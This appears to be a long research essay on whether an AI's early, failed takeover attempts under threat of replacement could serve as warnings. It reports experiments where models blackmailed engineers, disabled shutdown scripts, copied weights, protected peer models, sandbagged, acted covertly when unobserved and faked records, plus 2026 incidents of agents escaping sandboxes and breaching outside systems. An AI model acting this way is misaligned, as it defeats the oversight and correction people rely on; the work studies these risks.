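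Whether an early attempt lowers the total risk depends partly on the AI's action threshold. If the AI's abilities grow gradually, its first attempt succeeds with a probability close to that threshold, which ranged from 1% for a model with an alien successor to 48% for one with a good chance of succeeding later. An attempt with a 1% chance of success would lower the total risk if its failure cut a later risk of 30% by a fifth, but not if it cut that risk by only a fiftieth. Attempts with a 26% or 48% chance would raise the total risk in both cases. They would still raise it if the later risk were 50 to 60%, which fits those examples better, because a cut of a fifth would then lower the total risk only if the attempt's chance of success were below about 20%.

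Extreme pressure from the prospect of replacement can lead an AI system to make a takeover attempt weak enough to help us. Under milder pressure, the system waits until it has a decent chance of success, so any attempt it makes is dangerous.

Overconfidence improves this picture somewhat, because the break-even point applies to the AI's real chance of success, but the AI acts on its own estimate. A model that estimates its chance of success at 26% when it is really 3% could still leave us safer by trying. A sudden jump in ability makes the picture worse, because a desperate model may go straight from having no chance to having a good one.

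### Does a rush tell us how things will end?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that early attempts should hardly change how worried we are. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 10% chance of taking over and rushes because stronger systems are coming. If it expects those systems to be misaligned, it must think one of them is very likely to take over soon, so we are doomed unless we react extremely fast. If it expects them to be aligned, they will protect us, and we can probably already stop an AI that has a 10% chance.

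This argument relies on the AI's forecast being right. The systems that attack first are likely to be the ones with the strangest forecasts, so if one of them expects to lose to a misaligned successor, that is weak evidence that it would.

The argument also leaves out the possibility that a model rushes because it dislikes its prospects under human control. A model with no later chance to take over might value a future under humans at 0.02, on a scale where its own takeover scores 1. It would then attempt takeover with a 3% chance of success, even if it was certain that humans would otherwise stay in charge without help from any aligned superintelligence. Its early attempt would show that it placed little value on a future under humans, but would not be evidence about who would eventually win control.

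Most importantly, the value of an early attempt differs greatly between the two cases. If misaligned successors have a 90% chance of taking over, an attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth having even if its failure cuts the later risk by little more than 1%. If aligned successors are about to bring the later risk down to 5%, the same attempt can only do harm, because its own chance of success is higher than the risk it could help reduce. The commenter made a similar point, that early attempts might make an extreme pessimist slightly less worried and an extreme optimist slightly more, though for the pessimist the difference could be large.

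### Should anyone provoke early attempts?

The LessWrong proposal to give successive models dissimilar goals and replace them often would push their thresholds in the right direction, down, but it would also produce more attempts. Suppose one attempt has a 1% chance of success and its failure would cut the later risk from 30% to 24%. The total risk is then about 25%. Twenty such attempts have an 18% chance of producing a takeover. Even if all the failures together halved the later risk, the total would still be about 30%, so people would have gone through nineteen more attacks and be no safer than if there had been none.

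Anyone who wanted to stop after the first failure would have to be sure they had learned enough from it. They would also need to know beforehand that the model's chance of success was 1% rather than 15%, and a scheming model has a strong reason to hide its abilities. If developers chose goals blindly to keep them from overlapping, they would probably create misaligned models they could otherwise have avoided, which would raise the risk that the warning is supposed to reduce.

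A provoked attempt might also be less persuasive than a spontaneous one, because people could reasonably say that the company built an AI to misbehave and then threatened it until it did. That lowers *g*. If the later risk is 30% and a failed attempt cuts it by only 2%, to 29.4%, then even an attempt with a 1% chance of success does more harm than good.

The case is stronger for doing something similar with weak models in a sealed research setting. The reply to Barak about schemers that hide reliably suggests creating schemers whose goals are not allied, since these would be more likely to take risks or accept deals. A model that cannot get out has almost no chance of taking over, so the experiment would be worthwhile even if researchers learned only a little. They might learn only a little, because they would have to fool the model about its chances before it would try, and a model that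 is easy to fool may behave quite differently from one that isn't.

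## Experiments on models told that they will be replaced

Several research groups have told AI models that they were about to be replaced or shut down, and recorded what the models did. Most of the experiments used ordinary commercial models in simulated companies, and none of the models attempted a takeover. Some blackmailed people, disabled shutdown scripts or copied files, while others openly refused to work. In a few experiments the researchers changed one fact at a time, so we can compare the results with the theory.

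### Blackmail to avoid replacement

The test closest to the decision model is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in May 2025. Anthropic had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In the system prompt, Anthropic also told Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

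Anthropic also found that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, as the theory predicts. But Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable, so the difference in values raised the rate by at most 16 percentage points.

A model that cared only about outcomes would have no reason to stop a stronger successor with the same values. Opus 4 might have wanted to keep running for its own sake, doubted the emails, or paid little attention to what the successor valued.

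The test was also poorly suited to measuring the effect of value overlap, because Anthropic's description mentions no penalty for a failed threat. Suppose staying in service is worth 1 to the model, and being replaced is worth the overlap between its values and its successor's. If a failed threat changes nothing, the model gains by making a threat that has any chance of success, unless the overlap is perfect. Suppose instead that a failed threat halves the value of being replaced. The model should then make the threat if its chance of success is above 5% when the overlap is 0.1, but only if it is above 82% when the overlap is 0.9. A test with a real penalty could show much more about whether models care about their successors' values.

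Anthropic also designed the scenario so that Opus 4 could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When it had other choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes tests on a range of models, most of which turned to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar once researchers had removed the less harmful options. Outside such tests, a model facing replacement would rarely be so restricted, so we can't infer from these rates how often it would blackmail anyone.

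### Resisting shutdown and escaping

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, studied shutdown rather than replacement. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut them down. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 leading models. Some of them interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even though their instructions explicitly told them not to.

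Palisade later told the models more clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Resistance fell but persisted in most of the models, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered with the shutdown about 90% of the time. The fall suggests that some of the earlier resistance came from models trying to finish their assigned problems rather than from a wish to survive.

Models resisted shutdown more when Palisade told them they would never run again. This fits the decision model, in which having no later opportunity should make acting now more attractive. But permanent shutdown also makes a more dramatic story, and models trained on fiction might be responding to that.

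Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 would try to escape by copying its weights to an outside server. It did so in only a few cases, generally when Anthropic was about to retrain it in a clearly harmful way and the people running the outside server had set it up to receive models in that position. In one scenario, the model found planted evidence that its creators intended to replace it with a military model for Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. It copied its weights and wrote a log explaining why. This is roughly what the theory predicts when the successor's goals are abhorrent to the model and escape is easy, but Anthropic admits that the planted evidence was barely plausible.

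Opus 4 was much more willing to continue an escape than to start one. When told that it had already escaped, it usually carried on setting itself up outside Anthropic's control. Anthropic attributes this to excessive deference to the user, who was supposedly an earlier copy of the model.

Apollo Research, an outside testing group, saw more alarming behaviour in an early version of Opus 4. Apollo's tests largely followed the methods of earlier work, including its 2024 study *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. The early version left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs. It could also do badly on purpose when it learned that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version.

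Most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and the early version was far too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic fixed much of this before release. It believes the final model behaved about as well as its other models in such scenarios, though it had no results from the same tests.

### Protecting other models

A model can also act against the shutdown of a different model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that all of them sometimes protected both themselves and others. In the experiments, run by researchers led by Dawn Song at Berkeley, one model had to grade another model's work or manage the files that held that model's weights (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). If it did the job faithfully, the other model would be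 shut down, and nobody asked it to prevent this.

The models raised the other model's scores, changed settings to disable its shutdown, or copied its weights to another server. In 99.7% of trials, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights in up to 97% of trials, and in one case it changed the date on a file to make the file qualify for transfer. Models also protected peers that had been uncooperative or hostile towards them, though much less strongly.

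These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that misaligned systems will see each other as rivals. If models tend to protect each other, one that faces retirement may be able to rely on another to save a copy of it, and so have less reason to risk an early takeover attempt. Collusion would also be easier. But in the scenarios that Kahn describes, neither model was about to replace the other. A model gives up very little by helping another model, unless that model is its replacement, in which case helping could mean losing everything it wants.

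Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of trials when it was alone and in 31% when another model was present. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner". Kahn also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once they removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal. Song's prompts contained no such language either, which is consistent with the 1% rate when Gemini 3 Pro was alone.

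Most current models don't seem to resist shutdown much unless the scenario gives them a reason to, such as an urgent goal or a companion. Obsolescence pressure requires a model to have long-range goals of its own, apart from any the scenario gives it, and these experiments provide little evidence that models have them.

### Open and hidden resistance

Early, detectable takeover attempts require a model to act where people can see it, and Anthropic found that Opus 4 nearly always described its actions openly and made no attempt to hide them. Anthropic argues that it probably did not miss many subtle attempts, because a model of that ability would have made some half-subtle ones too, and dozens of hours of human review found only blatant ones. But when Anthropic instructed Opus 4 to secretly do something harmful during an ordinary task, it did both and always made the harmful part obvious.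 Its openness may therefore have been partly due to a lack of skill at hiding what it did.

Most of the models in Song's experiments acted covertly. Some graded the other model accurately when they thought people were watching, then changed the scores or copied the weights when they thought nobody was. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception. It refused to do work that would lead to another model's shutdown, called the shutdown "unethical", and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. Song did not know why it behaved differently.

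A model that acts only when nobody seems to be watching is at least responding to the risk of getting caught, and this is the best evidence in these experiments that models weigh their chances. But according to their published descriptions, none of the experiments varied the odds of success directly or changed how long the model had left. They therefore can't show the two things we would most like to know about obsolescence pressure: whether a model would act at odds of 10% but hold back at 1%, and whether it would get more reckless as its replacement approached.

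A model could also resist replacement by giving biased advice. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues (2026) in which a model decides whether a company should upgrade to new software. In one version the model is the system already in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. A model shows bias if it invents costs of switching when it is the incumbent but dismisses the same costs when it is the candidate. Comparing the two versions helps reveal this bias, since any single recommendation against an upgrade might be honest. Outside a laboratory, people would see the model's advice in only one of the two roles.

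### What newer models do

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in a more realistic setting. The researchers simulated a version of the coding tool Claude Code, running as a research assistant inside Anthropic, and asked it to help change, improve or monitor an AI model, for example by preparing training data or choosing a monitor. In some scenarios that model was a different, experimental one. In others it had the same name as the assistant, which the researchers call a "replacement threat" because the work would change the assistant itself. The assistant could protect the other model's behaviour, or its own, by doing the work badly.

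Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 all had many chances to commit sabotage, but the researchers confirmed no cases of it. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but every one that a person checked was a false alarm.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 did often refuse to take part, objecting to research that would reduce a model's autonomy and to work that contributed directly to their own training or deployment. Refusal is a kind of resistance that developers can see. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when highly confident of escaping detection, or might be waiting for some other trigger. A patient schemer like the fictional CoCo-Q could therefore have passed the same test.

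Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a newer model, describes an audit of about 3,200 simulated investigations. Anthropic rates Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on this audit. The scenarios included 163 that began with real working sessions, chosen because they offered good opportunities to subvert Anthropic's safety work. One measure is whether a model helps when a supposed copy of another AI asks it to smuggle out its weights or weaken a safeguard, which resembles the escapes that Opus 4 was so willing to continue. Anthropic saw no significant decline on this measure relative to recent models.

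Anthropic also reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from Opus 5's training and found no clear evidence of unexpected, coherent goals. In internal use, the model tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and it did so to complete the user's task. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, likewise reports that it takes risky actions on its own initiative less often than its predecessor, though Anthropic rates it as less aligned than the recent Opus and Mythos models.

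Some of the older results should no longer be taken as evidence of how models behave today. Apollo's warning about Opus 4 concerned an unfinished version, and the 84% blackmail rate comes from one 2025 model in a scenario with two options. But Opus 5's better scores can't be read as a lower blackmail rate, because they average over about 1,600 different scenarios and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. Anthropic also used its own models as investigator and judge.

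Current models will still act on their values when training threatens to remove those values. In Lynch and colleagues' 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview usually gave a false label when a true one would have trained ethical refusals out of future models. A model could do this without any goal of self-preservation. This behavior is arguably more relevant than blackmail to the argument about early takeover attempts, because a successor with different goals threatens the older model's goals even if nobody deletes the older model.

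### Acting a part or spotting a test

The models may be playing a role. Fiction and research papers often describe AI systems that resist being switched off, and a prompt about an affair and an imminent replacement resembles the start of such a story. Anthropic found direct evidence of role-playing in early versions of Opus 4. The training data included about 150,000 published transcripts from an earlier experiment on deceptive behaviour, and the model sometimes adopted the persona of the deceptive AI in them. Anthropic removed most of this behaviour with further training. Experiments on scheming can therefore affect the results of later ones if their transcripts enter the training data.

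Researchers can also deliberately train models to behave this way. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that were trained on short examples treating continued operation as worth protecting, then tested in 36 longer conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events. The models argued that replacing them would waste accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished tasks. A judge gave one such conversation 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the model neither refused anything nor deceived anyone. Someone who read only the transcript could easily conclude that the model wanted to keep running.

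Song's team lists role-play among several possible explanations for its results. Fortune (2026) mentions two more: models may have learned from human data to protect others, or they may have a general aversion to harming anything that seems to be an agent. Song replies that the practical implications are the same whatever the cause, because companies still need to monitor what their models are thinking and doing.

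Why a model misbehaves doesn't matter if the worry is that it copies files without permission, but it matters a lot for predicting takeover attempts. A model that calculates its chances will wait until its odds pass some threshold, whereas one that acts out a story will respond to cues in the story and might try something hopeless because its character would. Role-playing models could therefore produce more early failures than would be expected from models that calculate their odds, and people would learn little from those failures about patient schemers, the models they most need to find.

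Models may also recognise that they are being tested. This could make them behave better or encourage them to play along with the researchers' story, so it isn't obvious which way it distorts the results. Anthropic found possible signs of such recognition in just five of 414 transcripts of Opus 4. In the clearest one, the model told an investigator posing as an Anthropic employee that the conversation was a fiction meant to make it believe it might be replaced.

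Souly and colleagues found higher rates in their research scenarios. With its reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The simulation was fairly convincing when the task was ordinary coding, where even the best model could tell simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time. But the opportunities for sabotage made models suspicious, and they rated sessions with such opportunities as more like tests than real work. Souly and colleagues point out that some of this suspicion may be unavoidable, and that it would not make a test misleading if the same task would cause the same suspicion in real use.

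Outside experiments, a model that suspects it is being tested also has a reason to hold back. Suppose it has a 20% chance of success if an opportunity is real, but thinks there is a 50% chance that its developers have set a trap. Its overall chance of success is then 10%. Frequent, realistic testing could therefore deter some attempts. That would make the world safer, but it would also remove some of the early failures that people hope to learn from.

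Opus 5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested less often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic isn't sure why. When researchers examined its internal activity, they found cases where it was aware of a possible grader without mentioning it. So if fewer models mention a test, that doesn't mean fewer models notice it.

### Anthropic's commitments to retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic changed how it retires models. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives as one reason that some Claude models had taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The company promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly internally "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Häggström, *On model weight preservation*). It also promised to interview models before retiring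 them and to record their views. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The promise could reduce obsolescence pressure by making a future under human control worth more to the model. For the model with an alien successor, raising that value from 0.02 to 0.2 would lift the action threshold from 1% to 10%.

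But this works only for a model that values its own existence. A model that wants paperclips would care about being preserved only if it expected someone to run it again and let it pursue its goals. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again, but gives no date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praises the promise for going beyond anything he has seen at other AI labs, but thinks much more remains to be done, especially to keep older models accessible in practice. A misaligned successor that took over could also delete the stored weights, so the promise doesn't protect a model from the outcome that may worry it most.

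Models also have to know about the promise and believe it. The document that Anthropic uses to train Claude's character describes the plan to keep old weights. Kahn suggests that this might unintentionally give Claude the idea that preventing deletion is an important goal. Researchers could check by comparing models that know of the promise with models that don't, ideally in Palisade's setting, where the threat of permanent shutdown increased resistance.

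If the promise works, models would make fewer early attempts, but the attempts they did make would be more dangerous, because a model with a higher threshold waits for better odds. The promise would prevent an attempt if the model was retired before it reached those odds.

Giving models a way to object may do more to discourage secret interference than keeping their weights. Opus 4 preferred pleading to blackmail whenever it could plead, and Claude 3 Opus responded as well to the chance to raise an objection with a person as to an offer of payment. Opus 5 places more weight than earlier models on having such channels, including a say in how Anthropic develops its successor. A model that can argue openly for the values it wants in its successor has less need to interfere in secret. A schemer could use the same channel to push for a successor that shares its goals, but people could read its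 requests.

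## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about detection

Researchers running a laboratory test know when to look for misbehaviour and roughly what it will look like. Several times in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) broke into real organisations' systems when nobody expected it. These incidents show how long people take to notice an AI's unauthorised actions and then to understand them.

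No investigator described any of the incidents as a takeover attempt. The incidents are relevant mainly to the fourth step in the hopeful reading, where people notice an attempt and interpret it correctly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use in a more restricted form, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents instead found a way to leave each other messages, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and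 copied private data and code.

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

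Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to Dubach, the agents entered its production systems on 11 July and it cut them off on 13 July, after a campaign that totalled 17,613 actions. The security think tank IST notes in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* that Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the intrusion. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

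The intrusion was stopped after two days, too late to prevent most of it. The agents had taken less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of the system to having administrator-level access across several.

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The day before, it had received an alert about agents attacking its own internal systems. While investigating that alert, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had meanwhile found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so the two companies might have made the connection even without the alert.

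### Signs that OpenAI saw and misread

OpenAI could have known much sooner. Its agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and around 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

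On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded that service and it went down. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Within about a day, agents used a different flaw to get back on the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs. Its monitoring had worked on 27 June, a day after agents first took control of the service, but OpenAI took another 23 days to recognise how serious the agents' behaviour was. OpenAI said its incident-response leaders hadn't known about the message board or understood why it mattered. The company had repaired a security hole without asking why its models kept looking for one.

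The agents kept acting for hours after a correct alarm. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring, and took full control of one of the underlying machines.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about cheating. The system would help much less with a model like the fictional CoCo-Q, whose reasoning people cannot read.

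### Anthropic, the UK institute and others

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. The search covered 141,006 runs, according to Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic started it on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day, though the earliest dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

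The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, also had an incident that same week. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July and that staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm. The agent was still running when it reacted to the challenge,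 so someone outside AISI may have suspected the code before AISI knew anything was wrong.

In May, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it to collaborate on their tasks, and made some edits under a name that imitated its administrator's. The public learned of this only in early September, but OpenAI seems to have known long before, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). Meta also reported a breach in August that UKTN's *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?* describes as eerily similar to those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

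| Incident | Date of the acts | Discovery | Public disclosure | Who noticed first | Motive investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a wiki | May | Unclear | Early September | Unclear | Collaborating on set tasks |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal service | From 26 June | 27 June (alert), 5 July (extent) | August | OpenAI's monitoring | Cheating on a test |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face), 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face | Mainly learning how the test was scored |
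| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, in at least two cases | Solving exercises they took for simulations |
| Agents overstep in AISI's challenge | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | AISI's monitoring or the project's maintainer | Completing the set task |

The delay between the first act and its discovery was one day for the internal service, up to two days for Hugging Face and three for AISI. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents. Anthropic's earliest case went undiscovered for 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when in April it happened.

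Anthropic had the records of those runs all along, and it found all three cases within about a day of starting to look. Most of its delay therefore came from not searching, which is easier to fix than being unable to detect what an agent did.

Organisations usually disclosed incidents quickly once they understood what had happened. OpenAI took one day after making the link to Hugging Face, Anthropic took six days and AISI took seven. Two disclosures were slower. The takeover of OpenAI's internal service became public about a month after responders discovered its extent, and the wiki incident became public more than three months after the acts themselves.

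### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think that stealing solutions was a secondary aim. Within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had got the answer in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked.

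The two accounts overlap. Wijk and colleagues had AI assistants classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most had more than one reason. The assistants classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and only 21 as wanting to help other agents.

As it turned out, OpenAI wasn't running the check that the agents feared. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

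Many of the agents had been given a task that nobody could complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These 198 make up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

The evidence about the scorer became public on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. Hugging Face could shut the agents out without knowing what the attack was for. But a government deciding whether it had just seen a failed takeover attempt might not be able to wait six weeks for that evidence.

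Investigators reported no motive involving replacement by a newer model in any of these incidents. AISI attributes the agents' behaviour to the task it had set, and Anthropic's models were trying to complete exercises. The incidents therefore provide no direct evidence that the prospect of replacement pushes AI systems to act.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack faced a different kind of deadline, because each had a limited budget for the work it could do before its run ended. Agents running out of budget often volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others information about the scorer. One agent had plenty of budget left but expected to be disqualified anyway, and reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another cancelled its experiment because it put the risk to its own task above 10% and thought the result would probably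 add little.

This looks like the reasoning behind the action threshold, in which an AI takes bigger risks when it has less to lose. The agent that started the main message board also had a rough equivalent of a like-minded successor. It met a new agent with the same task and a far larger budget, and handed over its notes so that the new agent could continue the work.

But the agents were risking a test score, often under pressure from other agents. The newcomer also had the same assignment, whereas a model facing replacement may expect a successor with different goals. At most, the episode suggests that current agents consider how much they have left to lose when deciding what to risk.

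The incident is stronger evidence about collusion. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. They divided up the work and appointed coordinators, though their cooperation sometimes broke down. titotal expected thousands of very different AI systems to be too chaotic to conspire, but about 95% of the agents in this incident were copies of one model. An excerpt in the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* shows one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

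### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Many news stories, including Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, said that the agents had gone rogue. Techdirt objects that "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, similarly asks whether people should stop talking about faulty models as if they were human. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) instead described the AISI incident by saying that the institute "accidentally attacked other companies".

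Willison's wording is useful because it points to what people did. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests, and not told them to leave real people alone. Some of its instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI had also removed safeguards. It later found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when it ran them with the instructions and software from its public products.

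The agents were also pursuing goals people had set. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The article also suggests that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

The records that Wijk and colleagues later examined make that last suggestion hard to accept. ExploitGym's instructions allowed agents to use only one particular flaw, and the agents put enormous effort into getting around this rule. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. They were therefore misaligned, because they sought a passing score by means their developers did not intend. Nothing in their reported motives suggests they were scheming for lasting power.

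AISI's agents are harder to judge because the institute hasn't settled how far they believed they were in a fictional test. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and in some runs they overstepped even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents have the best excuse, since they at first believed their targets were simulated. But Paganini reports that the three models behaved differently once they saw evidence that the targets were real, so that belief may not excuse everything they did.

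According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three US agencies offered a more neutral term, "control incident," in October 2026. They define it as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing it. Investigators can apply this definition before they know why an agent acted.

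The attack on Hugging Face counts as a weak warning shot whatever we call the agents' behaviour, because the company lost private data and had to replace stolen credentials, and this harm didn't depend on whether the agents wanted a test score or world domination. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also calls the attack a warning shot. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, goes further in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and calls it a major one that "might be the last one we get".

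The AISI incident fits the weak sense less well because nobody has found any resulting harm, so it is better called a near miss. Anthropic's three breaches did affect real organisations, but when a model breaks into what it thinks is a simulation, the breach is better evidence of a badly configured test than of the model's goals. People can suspect developers' motives even when the evidence is clear. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products.

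### The cases nobody noticed

The table includes only incidents that somebody noticed. An intrusion that began in April and was discovered in July appears with a delay of about three months, while one that began in April and is still undiscovered doesn't appear at all. The typical delay is therefore probably longer than the delays in the table.

The three breaches at Anthropic give a rough idea of how many intrusions people might miss. If outside organisations generally noticed one intrusion in three, for every case they reported, the developer would find two more only by searching its own records. Three cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a lack of complaints from victims is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

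We can't get a general rate from the test results either. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. Most of that difference probably comes from the test conditions, since AISI chose to give its agents open internet access. AISI sees no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests. But testers keep detailed records and have a reason to read them, so incidents in tests are probably easier to find than incidents in ordinary use.

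The apparent wave of incidents in the summer of 2026 may also be partly the result of more searching. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find breaches from months earlier. OpenAI's investigation uncovered unauthorised activity going back to the spring, and AISI is auditing its past tests for behaviour it may have missed.

Companies can also know about an incident and not report it. In March 2026, Fortune pointed out that AI developers had no duty to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left some matters undisclosed even after publishing its technical report. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. METR says investigators would need to search a model's training records to learn how often similar incidents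 occur, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Records can also mislead the people who read them. Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, and seemed meant to fool an automated grader rather than people. But they had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, it described an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

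Most of the agents that people caught were conspicuous. They overloaded a shared service, sent tens of thousands of messages or argued with strangers in public. Traffic that an agent had routed through an anonymity network triggered AISI's alert, so the agent's attempt to hide helped expose it. An overconfident system that rushed into a takeover attempt might well be just as easy to notice. A patient schemer would have more reason to stay hidden, and we can infer little about how long it could do so from how quickly people caught these agents.

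## How people respond to warnings

A failed takeover attempt lowers later risk only if people act on it. Responses to past disasters have ranged from holding back an industry for decades to doing almost nothing.

### Disasters that did and didn't change policy

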